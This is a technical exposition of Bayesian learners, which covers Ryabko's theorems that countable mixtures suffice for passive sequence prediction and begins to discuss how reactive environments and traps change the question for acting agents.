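# Bayesian agents in environments that respond to their actions, and whether a countable prior can be optimal

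## Learners, environments and priors

A Bayesian learner assigns weights to several candidate descriptions of an unknown world and updates those weights as evidence comes in. In sequence prediction, the learner only observes, and its task is to give good probabilities for the next observation. In general reinforcement learning, the learner also acts, and its actions can change what it observes next and how much reward it receives.

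In *Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (2010), Daniil Ryabko, a mathematician then at the French research institute INRIA, proved that if some predictor works for every process in a class, then a Bayesian mixture of countably many members of the class works too. In the closing discussion, he raised a similar question about learners whose environment responds to them. He thought it worth finding out whether, if some learner is optimal in every environment of a given class, there must also be "a Bayesian learner with a countably supported prior that has this property too". A countably supported prior, or countable prior for short, puts all its weight on a finite set or on an infinite set whose members can be put in a numbered list.

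The answer depends on what "optimal" and "Bayesian learner" mean, and Ryabko defines neither term precisely. He qualifies "optimal" only with "asymptotically", in brackets, so the criterion is long-run performance. He expected the problem to be much more difficult than prediction. Ten years later he sounded even more guarded. In *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, Ryabko (2020) wrote that exploring an environment looks rather different from predicting one, and that there is "no reason to suppose" that his results on prediction carry over directly.

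### Processes and predictors

Take a finite set of symbols, such as *sunny* and *rainy*, and an endless series of observations $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ from that set. A process is a probability law $\mu$ for the whole series. It fixes the probability of every finite beginning, and with it the probability of the next symbol given the past:

$$\mu(x_{n+1}\mid x_1\ldots x_n)=\frac{\mu(x_1\ldots x_{n+1})}{\mu(x_1\ldots x_n)}.$$

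Each observation may depend on the entire past. A single fixed sequence that occurs with probability 1 also counts as a process.

A predictor is a rule that gives probabilities for the next symbol after any past. A classical example is Laplace's rule, which assumes that the sun rises with the same unknown probability every day, independently of other days. After $k$ sunrises in $n$ days, the rule gives a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ that the sun rises the next day. Laplace counted 5,000 years of unbroken sunrises, or 1,826,213 days, so the probability that the sun fails to rise tomorrow is 1 in 1,826,215.

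Multiplying a predictor's one-step probabilities along a sequence gives a probability for every finite initial segment. A predictor is therefore the same kind of mathematical object as a process, as Ryabko stresses, so one can build a predictor by combining the processes it might have to predict.

No predictor predicts every process well. For any predictor of zeros and ones, one can construct a sequence in which each symbol is the one the predictor considered less likely (either one, if they tie). The predictor then never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2, no matter how much of the sequence it has seen. Theorists therefore specify a class of processes that the predictor must handle and assume that the true process belongs to it. The class can be any set of processes, however large or unstructured.

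### Actions, rewards and histories

An agent is a learner that acts. In each cycle $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. The history $h_t$ is the record of all actions, observations and rewards up to and including cycle $t$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on agents in arbitrary environments, uses a robot as an example. Its actions move motors and send data over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

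Two rules generate the history between them. The policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a_t\mid h_{t-1})$ of the agent's next action, given the history so far. The environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(o_t r_t\mid h_{t-1}a_t)$ of the next observation and reward, given the history and the action just taken. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, write the probability of a whole history as a product in which the two rules alternate:

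$$\nu^{\pi}(h_n)=\pi(a_1)\,\nu(o_1r_1\mid a_1)\,\pi(a_2\mid h_1)\,\nu(o_2r_2\mid h_1a_2)\cdots\pi(a_n\mid h_{n-1})\,\nu(o_nr_n\mid h_{n-1}a_n).$$

A gambling machine has two levers, and its only feedback is a reward of 1 or 0. The left lever pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the right with probability 0.3. The policy picks its first lever by a fair coin toss, then repeats a lever that has just paid and switches otherwise. The history "left, paid, left, did not pay" has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.08. The factors 0.5 and 1 come from the policy, and 0.8 and 0.2 come from the environment.

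An environment does not assign probabilities to actions, so it does not define a process on its own. Fixing a policy turns it into a process whose symbols are whole cycles. The same environment yields a different process under each policy, and the agent's designer controls only the $\pi$ factors.

Both rules may use the complete history. Much of reinforcement learning assumes more, typically that the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past. The general theory drops that assumption but keeps some milder ones: actions and observations come from finite sets, rewards stay within fixed bounds, and the agent is outside its environment and affects it only through actions. This last assumption suits a chess program, but it suits a robot less well because the robot's computer is part of the world in which the robot acts.

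If the designer knows the environment, finding the best policy is a computational problem. If the designer knows only the class of environments, one policy has to serve for all of them, and a policy that earns more in one may earn less in another. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states the general problem in a way that is "vague on purpose" about what such a policy should achieve. One could demand the best possible long-run average reward in every environment of the class, or only the best future reward still attainable given the agent's own past.

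### Weather and chess

*Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture course by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, uses two examples to distinguish observing an environment from acting on it. In the weather example, a person must choose each day between an umbrella and sunglasses. With the umbrella, the loss is 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one; with the sunglasses, it is 0 on a sunny day and 1.0 on a rainy one. If rain has probability $q$, the expected loss is $0.1+0.2q$ with the umbrella and $q$ with the sunglasses, so the umbrella is better whenever $q$ exceeds 1/8. The choice does not affect tomorrow's weather, so minimising each day's expected loss also minimises the total.

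The weather is a passive environment because what the agent observes does not depend on its actions. Actions still affect the day's reward, since sunglasses are little use in the rain, but the agent needs only good probabilities for tomorrow's weather to make a good decision.

An environment is reactive if its later observations or rewards depend on what the agent does. In chess, for example, the next observation is the opponent's reply, which depends on the move just made, and the result comes only at the end of the game. A move that wins a knight now may lose the game ten moves later, so the player has to look ahead instead of always taking the best immediate gain. Whether share trading is reactive depends on its scale. A small investor can treat share prices much like the weather, as something their trades don't affect, but, as Hutter remarks, trading in large quantities influences the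 market.

Passive environments are the special case of the general formalism in which the probabilities of observations do not depend on the agent's actions. Ryabko's theorem applies to passive environments, and he asks whether a similar result holds when observations do depend on actions.

### Mixtures and Bayesian updating

A mixture is a weighted average of processes or environments. The Bayesian uses this average as a single model of the world. The weights are positive and sum to 1, and before any data arrive they form the prior.

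Suppose a coin is either fair or bent, the bent coin lands heads with probability 0.75, and each possibility starts with weight 0.5. The mixture gives heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. If the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by that coin's probability of heads, then divides by the total, 0.625, so that the weights again sum to 1.

| Coin | Weight before | Probability of heads | Product | Weight after heads |
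|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Bent | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.6 |

The new weights are the posterior, and they raise the probability of heads on the next toss to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65. If the coin had landed tails, the bent coin's weight would have dropped to 1/3 and the next probability of heads to about 0.58. Although each coin's tosses are independent, tosses under the mixture are not, because the first toss carries information about which coin it is. The mixture therefore gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.625 × 0.65, not 0.625 × 0.625.

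For processes $\mu_1,\mu_2,\ldots$ with prior weights $w_1,w_2,\ldots$ the general rule is

$$w_k(x_1\ldots x_n)=\frac{w_k\,\mu_k(x_1\ldots x_n)}{\sum_j w_j\,\mu_j(x_1\ldots x_n)}.$$

Processes that gave the data a higher probability gain weight at the expense of the rest.

Environments mix in the same way. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the mixture environment $\xi$ over a countable class by $\xi^{\pi}=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu^{\pi}$ for every policy $\pi$, so the probability of a history under the mixture is the weighted average of its probabilities under the members. The posterior update is again Bayes' rule, with the history as data, as in *Exploration Potential* (2016). The $\pi$ factors in the alternating product are the same for every environment, so they cancel, and only the responses to the agent's actions are evidence about the environment.

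A Bayesian predictor outputs the mixture's probabilities, but an agent with the same mixture must also choose actions. It can follow the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises expected reward under the mixture. AIXI, the best-known agent in this literature, does this with a prior over all computable environments. Alternatively, an agent can use Thompson sampling, where it draws one environment at random from the posterior and follows that environment's optimal policy for a while. Both kinds of agent update a prior by Bayes' rule, but they can behave very differently, and "Bayesian learner" in Ryabko's question could mean either.

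### Countable and uncountable classes

A set is countable if one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. The fractions between 0 and 1 are countable because one can list those with denominator 2, then those with denominator 3, and so on. The computable processes are also countable. Each has a program, a finite string of symbols, that calculates its probabilities, and one can list all programs in order of length because there are only finitely many of each length.

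The class of all possible coins is uncountable, because a coin's bias can be any real number from 0 to 1 and no numbered list contains all of these numbers. Given any such list, we can construct a number between 0 and 1 using only the digits 5 and 6 after the point, choosing the digit in its nth decimal place to differ from the one in the nth decimal place of the nth entry. The resulting number differs from every entry.

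Ryabko and Hutter consider countable classes large enough from a computational point of view, since a countable class can include every computable probability law. But Ryabko (2009), in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes*, the preprint of the 2010 paper, calls countable models insufficient in practice because they cannot include all of the coins, the simplest family in statistics.

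A prior cannot give positive weight to every member of an uncountable class. At most two members can have weight 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on. Going through these groups in turn lists every member with positive weight, so there are only countably many. For the coins, statisticians usually spread the prior evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and replace the sum in the mixture with an integral, which gives Laplace's rule. Each bias then has weight zero, and only ranges of biases have positive weight. A countable prior instead gives positive weight to each coin on a list, such as those whose bias is a fraction, and zero weight to all other coins.

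### Why a countable prior matters

Integrating over a class of processes requires specifying which subsets of the class have a probability, and then assigning those probabilities consistently. For coins, the bias is a natural scale for doing this. An arbitrary class may have no such scale, and it is hard to choose between the many ways of imposing one. Summing over a countable prior requires only a list of members and their weights. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, points out that even the usual mild technical assumptions about a class already give it a structure that makes up a large part of the solution.

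The other advantage is that the guarantees allow fewer exceptions. Theorems about Bayesian learners with spread-out priors often hold "with prior probability 1", which permits exceptions as long as their total prior weight is zero. Under the even prior on coins, all the fractions together have weight zero, so such a theorem could fail for every coin whose bias is a fraction. For coins, a direct proof for each bias can usually rule out these exceptions. For classes without a natural scale, there may be no way to rule them out, and Ryabko notes that some well-defined Bayesian predictors fail on large parts of their class.

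Under a countable prior, no member with positive weight can be such an exception, because its weight would contradict the theorem. The theorem doesn't rule out exceptions among members without positive weight. A guarantee for them needs a proof that covers every member of the class. Ryabko proved this kind of guarantee for prediction and asked whether it also holds for agents.

His question is therefore easier to state for a countable class, where one can give every member a positive weight and need only ask whether some Bayesian learner matches the optimal one. For an uncountable class, one must also ask whether a countable selection of environments can stand in for all the rest. In either case, a positive answer would show that a suitable prior exists but not how to find it. Even for prediction, where Ryabko proved that such a prior exists whenever any predictor works, he knows of no general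 method for finding it.

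## Why a countable prior is enough for passive prediction

Whether a predictor works for a process depends on the standard for comparing its probabilities with the true ones. Ryabko proved his 2010 theorem for two standards. No predictor meets the stricter one for the class of all coins, while a single predictor meets the milder one for every stationary process, meaning every process whose probabilities stay the same when the starting time shifts. The proof for the stricter standard is short, and the proof for the milder one repeats its central step for every length of data.

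### Two ways to compare probabilities

Suppose the process $\mu$ generates the data and $\rho$ is the predictor. After the observations $x_1\ldots x_n$, each of the two gives a conditional probability to any event $A$ about the infinite sequence. The event may concern the next symbol, or something as remote as whether the symbol 1 appears infinitely often. The total variation distance is the largest disagreement over all such events:

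$$v(\mu,\rho,x_1\ldots x_n)=\sup_A\,\bigl|\mu(A\mid x_1\ldots x_n)-\rho(A\mid x_1\ldots x_n)\bigr|.$$

The predictor $\rho$ predicts $\mu$ in total variation if this distance tends to 0 with $\mu$-probability 1.

The second comparison concerns only the next symbol and uses log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The Kullback-Leibler divergence at one step is the amount by which the predictor's expected log loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knows $\mu$. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.75 and the predictor always says 0.5, the divergence is $0.75\log(0.75/0.5)+0.25\log(0.25/0.5)$, or about 0.19 bits per toss. When one adds up the steps and takes the expectation over the data, the one-step probabilities multiply together and leave

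$$L_n(\mu,\rho)=\mathbf{E}_\mu\log\frac{\mu(x_1\ldots x_n)}{\rho(x_1\ldots x_n)}.$$

The predictor $\rho$ predicts $\mu$ in expected average Kullback-Leibler divergence, or "on average" for short, if $L_n(\mu,\rho)/n$ tends to 0.

A predictor's average loss can tend to 0 even though it fails completely in total variation. In one example, the data consist only of 1s, and the predictor gives the symbol 1 probability 1 at every step except steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where it gives 1/2. Each exception adds one bit of log loss, so the total after 1,000 steps is 10 bits and the average per step tends to 0. But infinitely many exceptions always lie ahead, so the predictor gives probability 0 to seeing only 1s from now on, while the true probability is 1.

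### Total variation and events of probability zero

A process $\mu$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $\rho$ if every event with positive probability under $\mu$ also has positive probability under $\rho$. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that $\rho$ then predicts $\mu$ in total variation, and Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the converse in 1994.

The converse is easier to see. Suppose some event has positive probability under $\mu$ and probability 0 under $\rho$. Its probability under $\rho$ stays 0 whatever the data, but if the event is going to occur, its conditional probability under $\mu$ converges to 1. In the other direction, absolute continuity makes the ratio $\mu(x_1\ldots x_n)/\rho(x_1\ldots x_n)$ converge to a finite positive number, with $\mu$-probability 1. Once the ratio is nearly constant, $\mu$ and $\rho$ must nearly agree about all future observations.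 Ryabko shows in his 2020 book that the total variation distance always converges to either 0 or 1, with $\mu$-probability 1.

A mixture over a countable class satisfies this condition. If $\nu=\sum_k w_k\mu_k$ with positive weights, then the probability of any event under $\nu$ is at least $w_k$ times its probability under $\mu_k$, so every $\mu_k$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $\nu$. The best-known example, which Ray Solomonoff studied in 1978, is a mixture of all computable processes. It predicts each of them in total variation, although it is not itself computable.

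No predictor, including Laplace's rule, passes this test for the class of all coins. Let $T_p$ be the set of sequences in which the fraction of heads tends to $p$. The coin with bias $p$ gives $T_p$ probability 1, so a predictor that passes would have to give every $T_p$ positive probability. But there are uncountably many biases $p$, and because the sets $T_p$ do not overlap, a predictor can give positive probability to only countably many of them, just as a prior can give positive weight to only countably many members of a class.

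### The proof for total variation

By Ryabko's first theorem, if some $\rho$ predicts every member of a class $\mathcal{C}$ in total variation, then so does a mixture of countably many members of $\mathcal{C}$, with any positive weights. This holds even when $\mathcal{C}$ is uncountable. For example, suppose someone secretly picks a fair coin with probability $\theta$ and a biased one otherwise, then tosses it forever. Each $\theta$ between 0 and 1 gives a different process, and an equal mixture of the two coins predicts them all.

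The proof starts with the density of each $\mu$ in the class with respect to $\rho$, which exists because $\mu$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $\rho$. This density is the limit of the ratio $\mu(x_1\ldots x_n)/\rho(x_1\ldots x_n)$ along a sequence. Let $T_\mu$ now be the set of sequences on which the density is positive. This set has probability 1 under $\mu$ and positive probability under $\rho$.

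Ryabko then chooses members one at a time, always taking one whose set adds nearly as much new $\rho$-probability as possible. For the first choice $\mu_1$, $\rho(T_{\mu_1})$ is within 1/2 of the largest $\rho(T_\mu)$ in the class. The second choice adds an amount within 1/4 of the largest possible addition to $T_{\mu_1}$, the third within 1/8 of the largest addition to the first two sets, and so on. The additions do not overlap and their total $\rho$-probability is at most 1, so their individual probabilities shrink to 0.

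After countably many choices, the chosen sets cover each $T_\mu$ except for a part of $\rho$-probability 0. Suppose instead that, for some member $\mu$, the part of $T_\mu$ outside all the chosen sets had $\rho$-probability $\delta>0$. Then an addition of at least $\delta$ would have been available at every stage, so the additions could not have shrunk to 0. In the example with two coins, any single member with $\theta$ strictly between 0 and 1 covers everything.

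It remains to show that the mixture $\nu=\sum_k w_k\mu_k$ of the chosen members gives positive probability to every event $A$ that has positive probability under some $\mu$ in the class. The union of the chosen sets has probability 1 under $\mu$, so the part of $A$ inside it has positive probability under $\mu$, and hence under $\rho$. Some chosen set $T_{\mu_k}$ must then intersect $A$ in a set of positive $\rho$-probability. The density of $\mu_k$ is positive on this intersection, so $\mu_k(A)>0$ and $\nu(A)\ge w_k\mu_k(A)>0$. By the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, $\nu$ predicts $\mu$ in total variation.

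The total probability of the given predictor $\rho$ is 1, which limits how many members of the class can each contribute something substantially new. The proof therefore works for a class of any size and doesn't need a natural scale on the class.

### What a small weight costs

The results on average divergence rest on one inequality. A mixture $\nu=\sum_k w_k\mu_k$ gives every string of data at least $w_k$ times the probability that its component $\mu_k$ gives it. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides yields

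$$-\log\nu(x_1\ldots x_n)\le-\log\mu_k(x_1\ldots x_n)+\log\frac{1}{w_k}.$$

The mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any component $k$ by at most $\log(1/w_k)$, where $w_k$ is the component's prior weight. A component with weight 1/1,000 adds at most 10 bits, and one with weight 1/1,000,000 at most 20 bits. These are totals for the whole run, so the excess per step goes to zero as the data accumulate. An agent that acts has no similar limit on the harm a small prior weight can do.

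Ryabko remarks that the inequality can take some time to absorb, because the extra loss depends only on the prior weight, not on the posterior weights or the process that generates the data. The data need not come from any component of the mixture.

This last point rescues the coins. Mix all coins whose bias is a fraction, with any positive weights, and let the true coin have an arbitrary bias $p$. For every fraction $q$, the inequality gives

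$$\frac{1}{n}L_n(\mu_p,\nu)\le\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{w_q}+d(p,q),\qquad d(p,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The first term tends to 0, and choosing $q$ close enough to $p$ makes $d(p,q)$ as small as we like. The average divergence therefore tends to 0 for every $p$, including the uncountably many biases that have no weight in the prior.

Suppose the true bias is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.7071$, which is irrational. The component with bias 0.7 has a divergence of about 0.00017 bits per toss, and the component with bias 0.707 has a divergence of about 0.00000004. If their weights are 1/1,000 and 1/1,000,000, the bound from the 0.7 component is tighter at first because its fixed term is 10 bits lower. After roughly 57,000 tosses, the bound from the 0.707 component is tighter. The mixture satisfies both bounds at all times, so no one has to decide when to switch.

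The same method covers processes with finite memory, where the probability of the next symbol depends only on the last $k$ symbols. If the symbols are zeros and ones, such a process is described by $2^k$ probabilities, one for each possible string of $k$ symbols, and a countable prior can include every process whose probabilities are all rational. Mixing over every $k$ gives a countable mixture that predicts every stationary process on average. Boris Ryabko constructed a predictor for this class in 1988.

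### When the weights matter

In total variation, any positive weights work, because changing them does not change which events have probability 0. In average divergence, whether the prior succeeds can depend on the weights. Ryabko gives an example in which component $k$ outputs $k$ zeros and then only ones. The true sequence is all zeros, so it is not among the components.

After $n$ zeros, only the components with $k\ge n$ are still consistent with the data, and the mixture's probability for the data is the sum of their prior weights. With weights proportional to $1/k^2$, this sum is roughly $0.6/n$, so the cumulative log loss is about $\log n$ bits. With weights of $2^{-k}$, the sum is exactly $2^{-(n-1)}$ and the loss is $n-1$ bits.

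| Zeros seen | Total loss with weights proportional to $1/k^2$ | Total loss with weights $2^{-k}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 bits | 9 bits |
| 100 | 7.4 bits | 99 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.7 bits | 999 bits |

With the first set of weights, the probability of another zero is about 0.99 after 100 zeros and tends to 1 as more zeros appear. With the second set, it stays at 1/2 however many zeros have appeared.

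For a coin, one fixed component is enough to reach any given accuracy, and its weight adds only a constant to the total loss. In this example, every component eventually fails, so the mixture has to rely on later and later components, whose weights keep falling. The average loss still goes to zero if $\log(1/w_k)$ grows more slowly than $k$, as it does for weights proportional to $1/k^2$ but not for $2^{-k}$.

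### The proof for average divergence

Ryabko's second theorem has the same form as the first. If some $\rho$ predicts every member of $\mathcal{C}$ on average, then so does a mixture of countably many members, this time with suitably chosen weights. The proof can't use densities as the first did, because in the interesting cases the ratio $\rho(x_1\ldots x_n)/\mu(x_1\ldots x_n)$, for $\mu$ in $\mathcal{C}$, tends to 0. But since $\rho$ predicts $\mu$ on average, this ratio typically falls more slowly than exponentially, and Ryabko uses it in place of a density, treating each length $n$ separately.

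For a fixed length $n$ and each member $\mu$, let $T^n_\mu$ be the set of strings of length $n$ with $\mu(x_1\ldots x_n)\ge\rho(x_1\ldots x_n)/n$. The strings outside this set have a total $\mu$-probability of at most $1/n$, because $\mu$ gives each of them less than $1/n$ of the probability that $\rho$ does. We then choose members greedily as before, each time taking one whose set adds the most new $\rho$-probability. This process stops because there are only finitely many strings of length $n$. The mixture $\nu_n$ gives the $k$th chosen member a weight proportional to $1/k^2$.

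The crucial question is how far down the list one must go to cover most of what a given $\mu$ is likely to produce. The additions never grow from one choice to the next and sum to at most 1, so after $j$ choices the uncovered part of $T^n_\mu$ has a $\rho$-probability of at most $1/j$. If that part were likely under $\mu$, then $\rho$ would suffer a large loss on it. Ryabko turns this into the bound

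$$\mu(\text{uncovered part of }T^n_\mu)\le\frac{L_n(\mu,\rho)+\log n+c}{\log j},$$

where $c$ depends only on the number of symbols. Since $L_n(\mu,\rho)$ grows more slowly than $n$, one can choose $j$ so that $\log j$ also grows more slowly than $n$ but faster than the numerator. If $L_n(\mu,\rho)$ is about $\sqrt n$, for example, $\log j=n^{3/4}$ will do. The uncovered probability then tends to 0, and the weight of the $j$th member costs about $2n^{3/4}$ bits, a vanishing amount per step.

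Each $\nu_n$ is built for strings of one length, so Ryabko combines them for all $n$ into a single mixture, with weights proportional to $1/n^2$. This adds about $2\log n$ bits to the loss. On the covered strings, the final mixture's loss exceeds that of $\rho$ by at most $3\log n+2\log j$ plus a constant.

The uncovered strings are unlikely, but if the mixture gave probability 0 to even one of them, its expected loss would be infinite. Ryabko therefore gives half of the total weight to a safeguard. For each length and each string that has positive probability under some member, the safeguard includes a member that gives the string at least half of the largest probability any member gives it. The excess loss on an uncovered string then grows at most in proportion to $n$, and since the probability of such strings tends to 0, so does their contribution to the expected excess loss per step.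 The whole mixture has countably many components, all of which belong to $\mathcal{C}$.

The construction gives no practical way to find the prior, because it starts from a predictor $\rho$ that already works and searches the whole class for the best addition at each stage.

### Classes with unavoidable loss

The 2010 theorem assumes that some predictor's average loss vanishes on every member of the class. Many natural classes have no such predictor. Someone may replace a coin by another at unpredictable moments, for instance, so often that the learner keeps having to start again. The benchmark is then the minimax loss, the smallest long-run average loss that a predictor can guarantee over the whole class:

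$$V_{\mathcal{C}}=\inf_\rho\,\sup_{\mu\in\mathcal{C}}\,\limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}L_n(\mu,\rho).$$

In *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, Ryabko proved that for every class $\mathcal{C}$, some countable mixture of members attains $V_{\mathcal{C}}$. He also proved that for any predictor $\rho$, there is a countable mixture whose long-run average loss is no greater than that of $\rho$ on any member.

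One of his examples shows why this is surprising. The class contains every sequence of zeros and ones in which the fraction of ones tends to 1/3, each as a process that produces that sequence with certainty. A coin that gives a one with probability 1/3 attains the minimax loss, about 0.918 bits per symbol. But that coin is not in the class, and a countable prior can include only a negligible part of the sequences in the class.

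A mixture only needs to match the data up to the current length. About $2^{0.918n}$ strings of length $n$ contain close to one third ones. For each such string, we can choose one member of the class that begins with it, and divide the weight equally among the chosen members. If the first $n$ symbols of a sequence in the class have a fraction of ones close enough to 1/3, the sequence matches a chosen member up to length $n$, and that member's weight adds about $0.918n$ bits to the mixture's log loss. Repeating this for lengths 2, 4, 8 and so on, with slowly falling weights and tighter margins around 1/3, gives a countable mixture that does as well as the coin.

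The 2010 construction would guarantee only twice the minimax loss, which is enough when that loss is 0. To remove the factor of two, Ryabko groups the strings by how much more probability $\mu$ gives them than $\rho$ does. Among the strings for which this factor is about $2^{an}$, those still uncovered after Ryabko has chosen $l$ measures have a $\rho$-probability of at most $1/l$ and so a $\mu$-probability of at most about $2^{an}/l$. Slightly more than $2^{an}$ measures therefore suffice. The last of these has a small weight, which adds about $an$ bits to the loss. But it also gives the strings it covers about $2^{an}$ times the probability that $\rho$ gives them, which subtracts about $an$ bits. These cancel if the weights fall only slightly faster than $1/k$, so Ryabko uses weights proportional to $1/(k\log^2k)$. Weights of $1/k^2$ would add about $2an$ bits and still subtract only $an$.

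When the minimax loss is positive, a predictor that attains it can still be improved. It must have a positive average loss on some member of the class. Mixing the predictor with that member in equal weights reduces the average loss on that member to 0 and adds at most one bit to the total loss on any other member. The minimax criterion bounds only the worst-case loss, and many predictors that meet it differ on the other members.

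### The price at finite lengths

Both theorems concern the limit, so they leave open the possibility that every Bayesian predictor does badly for a very long time. *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* (Ryabko, 2018) rules this out. It shows that for any class $\mathcal{C}$ and any predictor $\rho$, there is a single countable mixture of members of $\mathcal{C}$ whose total loss exceeds that of $\rho$ by at most $8\log n+O(\log\log n)$ bits, for every length $n$ and whichever member generates the data. The proof refines the sorting argument by using narrower bands of strings as $n$ grows. The product of the weights and thresholds then falls roughly as $1/n^8$, which gives the $8\log n$ term. The $O(\log\log n)$ term grows with the size of the alphabet, but its constants are small and Ryabko gives them explicitly.

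Over one million steps, $8\log n$ is about 160 bits, or 0.00016 bits per step. This is negligible for a class in which the best predictor loses a fixed amount at every step, but not for an easy class such as coins. The best achievable total for coins is about $\frac12\log n+1$, or 11 bits over the same length, so a good prior over coins does far better than the general bound guarantees. In his 2020 book, Ryabko calls the remaining gap significant and suggests looking for better bounds for classes of this kind.

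Ryabko showed that no constant could replace $8\log n$ for all classes, using the class of binary sequences that contain only zeros from some point on. This class is countable, and if a mixture gives every member positive weight, its total loss on each member is bounded by a constant. But the constant depends on the member, and for any given length, some members still contain ones beyond it.

Such a mixture can lose more than a predictor that always gives both symbols probability 1/2, which loses exactly $n$ bits in $n$ steps. Let $W_n$ be the prior weight of the sequences that contain only zeros from step $n$ on. Every member of the class is eventually all zeros, so $W_n$ tends to 1. The $2^{n-1}$ strings of length $n$ that end in a one share at most the remaining weight, $1-W_n$, so at least one has a probability of at most $(1-W_n)/2^{n-1}$. On a member of the class that begins with this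 string, the mixture loses at least $n-1+\log\frac{1}{1-W_n}$ bits. Its excess loss over the other predictor therefore grows without limit as $n$ increases, though on a different member for each $n$. Depending on the prior, this lower bound on the excess may grow as slowly as one likes, which leaves it far below the upper bound of order $\log n$.

The example also shows why Ryabko could not just find the best worst-case predictor for each length and mix them. For every length, the fair coin is the best worst-case predictor for this class, since all $2^n$ strings are possible beginnings. A mixture of fair coins is again a fair coin, so it always assigns probability 1/2 to the next bit being zero, even after the zeros have begun.

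### Data from outside the class

So far the true process has belonged to the class, which Ryabko calls the realizable case. In the non-realizable case, any process may generate the data, and the members of the class are treated as experts. The aim is to keep regret small, where regret is the predictor's loss minus the loss of the best expert on the same data.

A mixture over a countable class assigns every data sequence at least $w_k$ times the probability that expert $k$ assigns it. Its log-loss regret against expert $k$ therefore never exceeds $\log(1/w_k)$, whatever the source of the data. For prediction in total variation, predicting every member of a class is equivalent to predicting every process that some member predicts, even if the class is uncountable.

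When error is measured by average divergence, there are uncountable classes of experts against which every Bayesian fails. Ryabko's counterexample uses the symbols 0, 1 and 2. It again starts from the sequences of zeros and ones in which the fraction of ones tends to 1/3, but now the fraction must converge at a certain minimum speed. Each such sequence $x$ has its own expert. As long as the data agree with $x$, the expert gives a one probability 1/3 and a zero probability 2/3. After the first disagreement, it gives the symbol 2 probability 1 forever.

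On its own sequence, each expert loses about 0.918 bits per symbol. A coin with probability 1/3 of a one does just as well on all these sequences, and Ryabko extends it to a predictor whose average regret vanishes whatever process generates the data. A Bayesian mixture of the experts does much worse. After $n$ symbols, only the experts whose sequences begin the same way still give the data positive probability. There are about $2^{0.918n}$ typical beginnings, so the experts that share a typical one have a total prior weight of at most about $2^{-0.918n}$. This small weight adds 0.918 bits per symbol to the 0.918 bits the experts lose. The total of 1.84 bits is worse than the 1.58 bits lost by giving all three symbols equal probability.

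The argument applies to every prior over these experts, countable or not. Ryabko argues that it also rules out other ways of combining them, because each expert already gives its own sequence too little probability to allow a further penalty. Yet the same class is easy to predict in the realizable case, where one of the experts generates the data. Each symbol then departs from that expert's sequence with probability at least 1/3, and after the first departure every symbol is 2.

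Ryabko therefore advises choosing a class large enough to contain the true process, even if the minimax loss becomes positive. If some aspect of the data is unknown, the class can leave that aspect arbitrary. A countable mixture then attains the best possible guarantee, whereas if a smaller class excludes the true process, there may be no useful way to combine its members.

Ryabko also found an intermediate case in which countable mixtures still suffice. The data may come from outside the class, but at least one member must predict them with vanishing average loss. If any predictor succeeds on all such data, then so does a countable mixture of members. No such predictor exists for some familiar classes, including the stationary processes. For every fixed sequence, Ryabko constructs a stationary process that predicts it with a total loss of only about $2\log n$. A predictor that succeeded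 wherever some stationary process succeeds would therefore have to predict every sequence, which is impossible.

Under average divergence, a predictor that works for a process still works after being mixed with any other predictor, and all the results for this loss depend on that property. Ryabko points out that the property fails for Kullback-Leibler divergence without averaging over time, where the per-step error must converge to zero. His 2020 book left open whether countable mixtures remain sufficient under other losses.

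## What changes when the environment responds to actions

Ryabko's theorems on countable mixtures concern a predictor whose forecasts have no effect on the data, so it learns as much from the next symbol after a bad forecast as after a good one. An agent's actions, by contrast, always affect the data it learns from next. A bad action may also shut the agent out of later rewards or leave it without the evidence that would correct the mistake.

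### Traps

A trap is a situation that an action can lead to and from which the agent can never regain the best reward previously available. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gave the example that is now standard. It has two actions, 0 and 1, and two environments, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. In $\mu_1$, an agent that starts with action 1 receives a reward of 1 in every cycle, and an agent that starts with action 0 receives 0 in every cycle. In $\mu_0$, these rewards are swapped. Later actions make no difference in either environment.

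An agent that knows its environment collects a total reward of 1,000 over 1,000 cycles. Any other agent must choose its first action without evidence. If it chooses action 1 with probability 0.7, its expected total is 700 in $\mu_1$ and 300 in $\mu_0$. Whatever the probability, the two totals add up to 1,000, so in at least one environment the agent's expected total is at most half the maximum. Hutter concludes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that no single agent can perform well in both environments.

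The agent learns from its first reward which environment it is in, but by then it can no longer use the knowledge. A Bayesian with weight 0.9 on $\mu_1$ and 0.1 on $\mu_0$ chooses action 1, and if the environment is $\mu_0$, it earns nothing forever. By contrast, suppose a predictor puts the same weights on two processes, one that produces only 1s and one that produces only 0s. If the less likely process is the true one, the predictor loses $\log 10$, or about 3.3 bits, over the whole infinite run.

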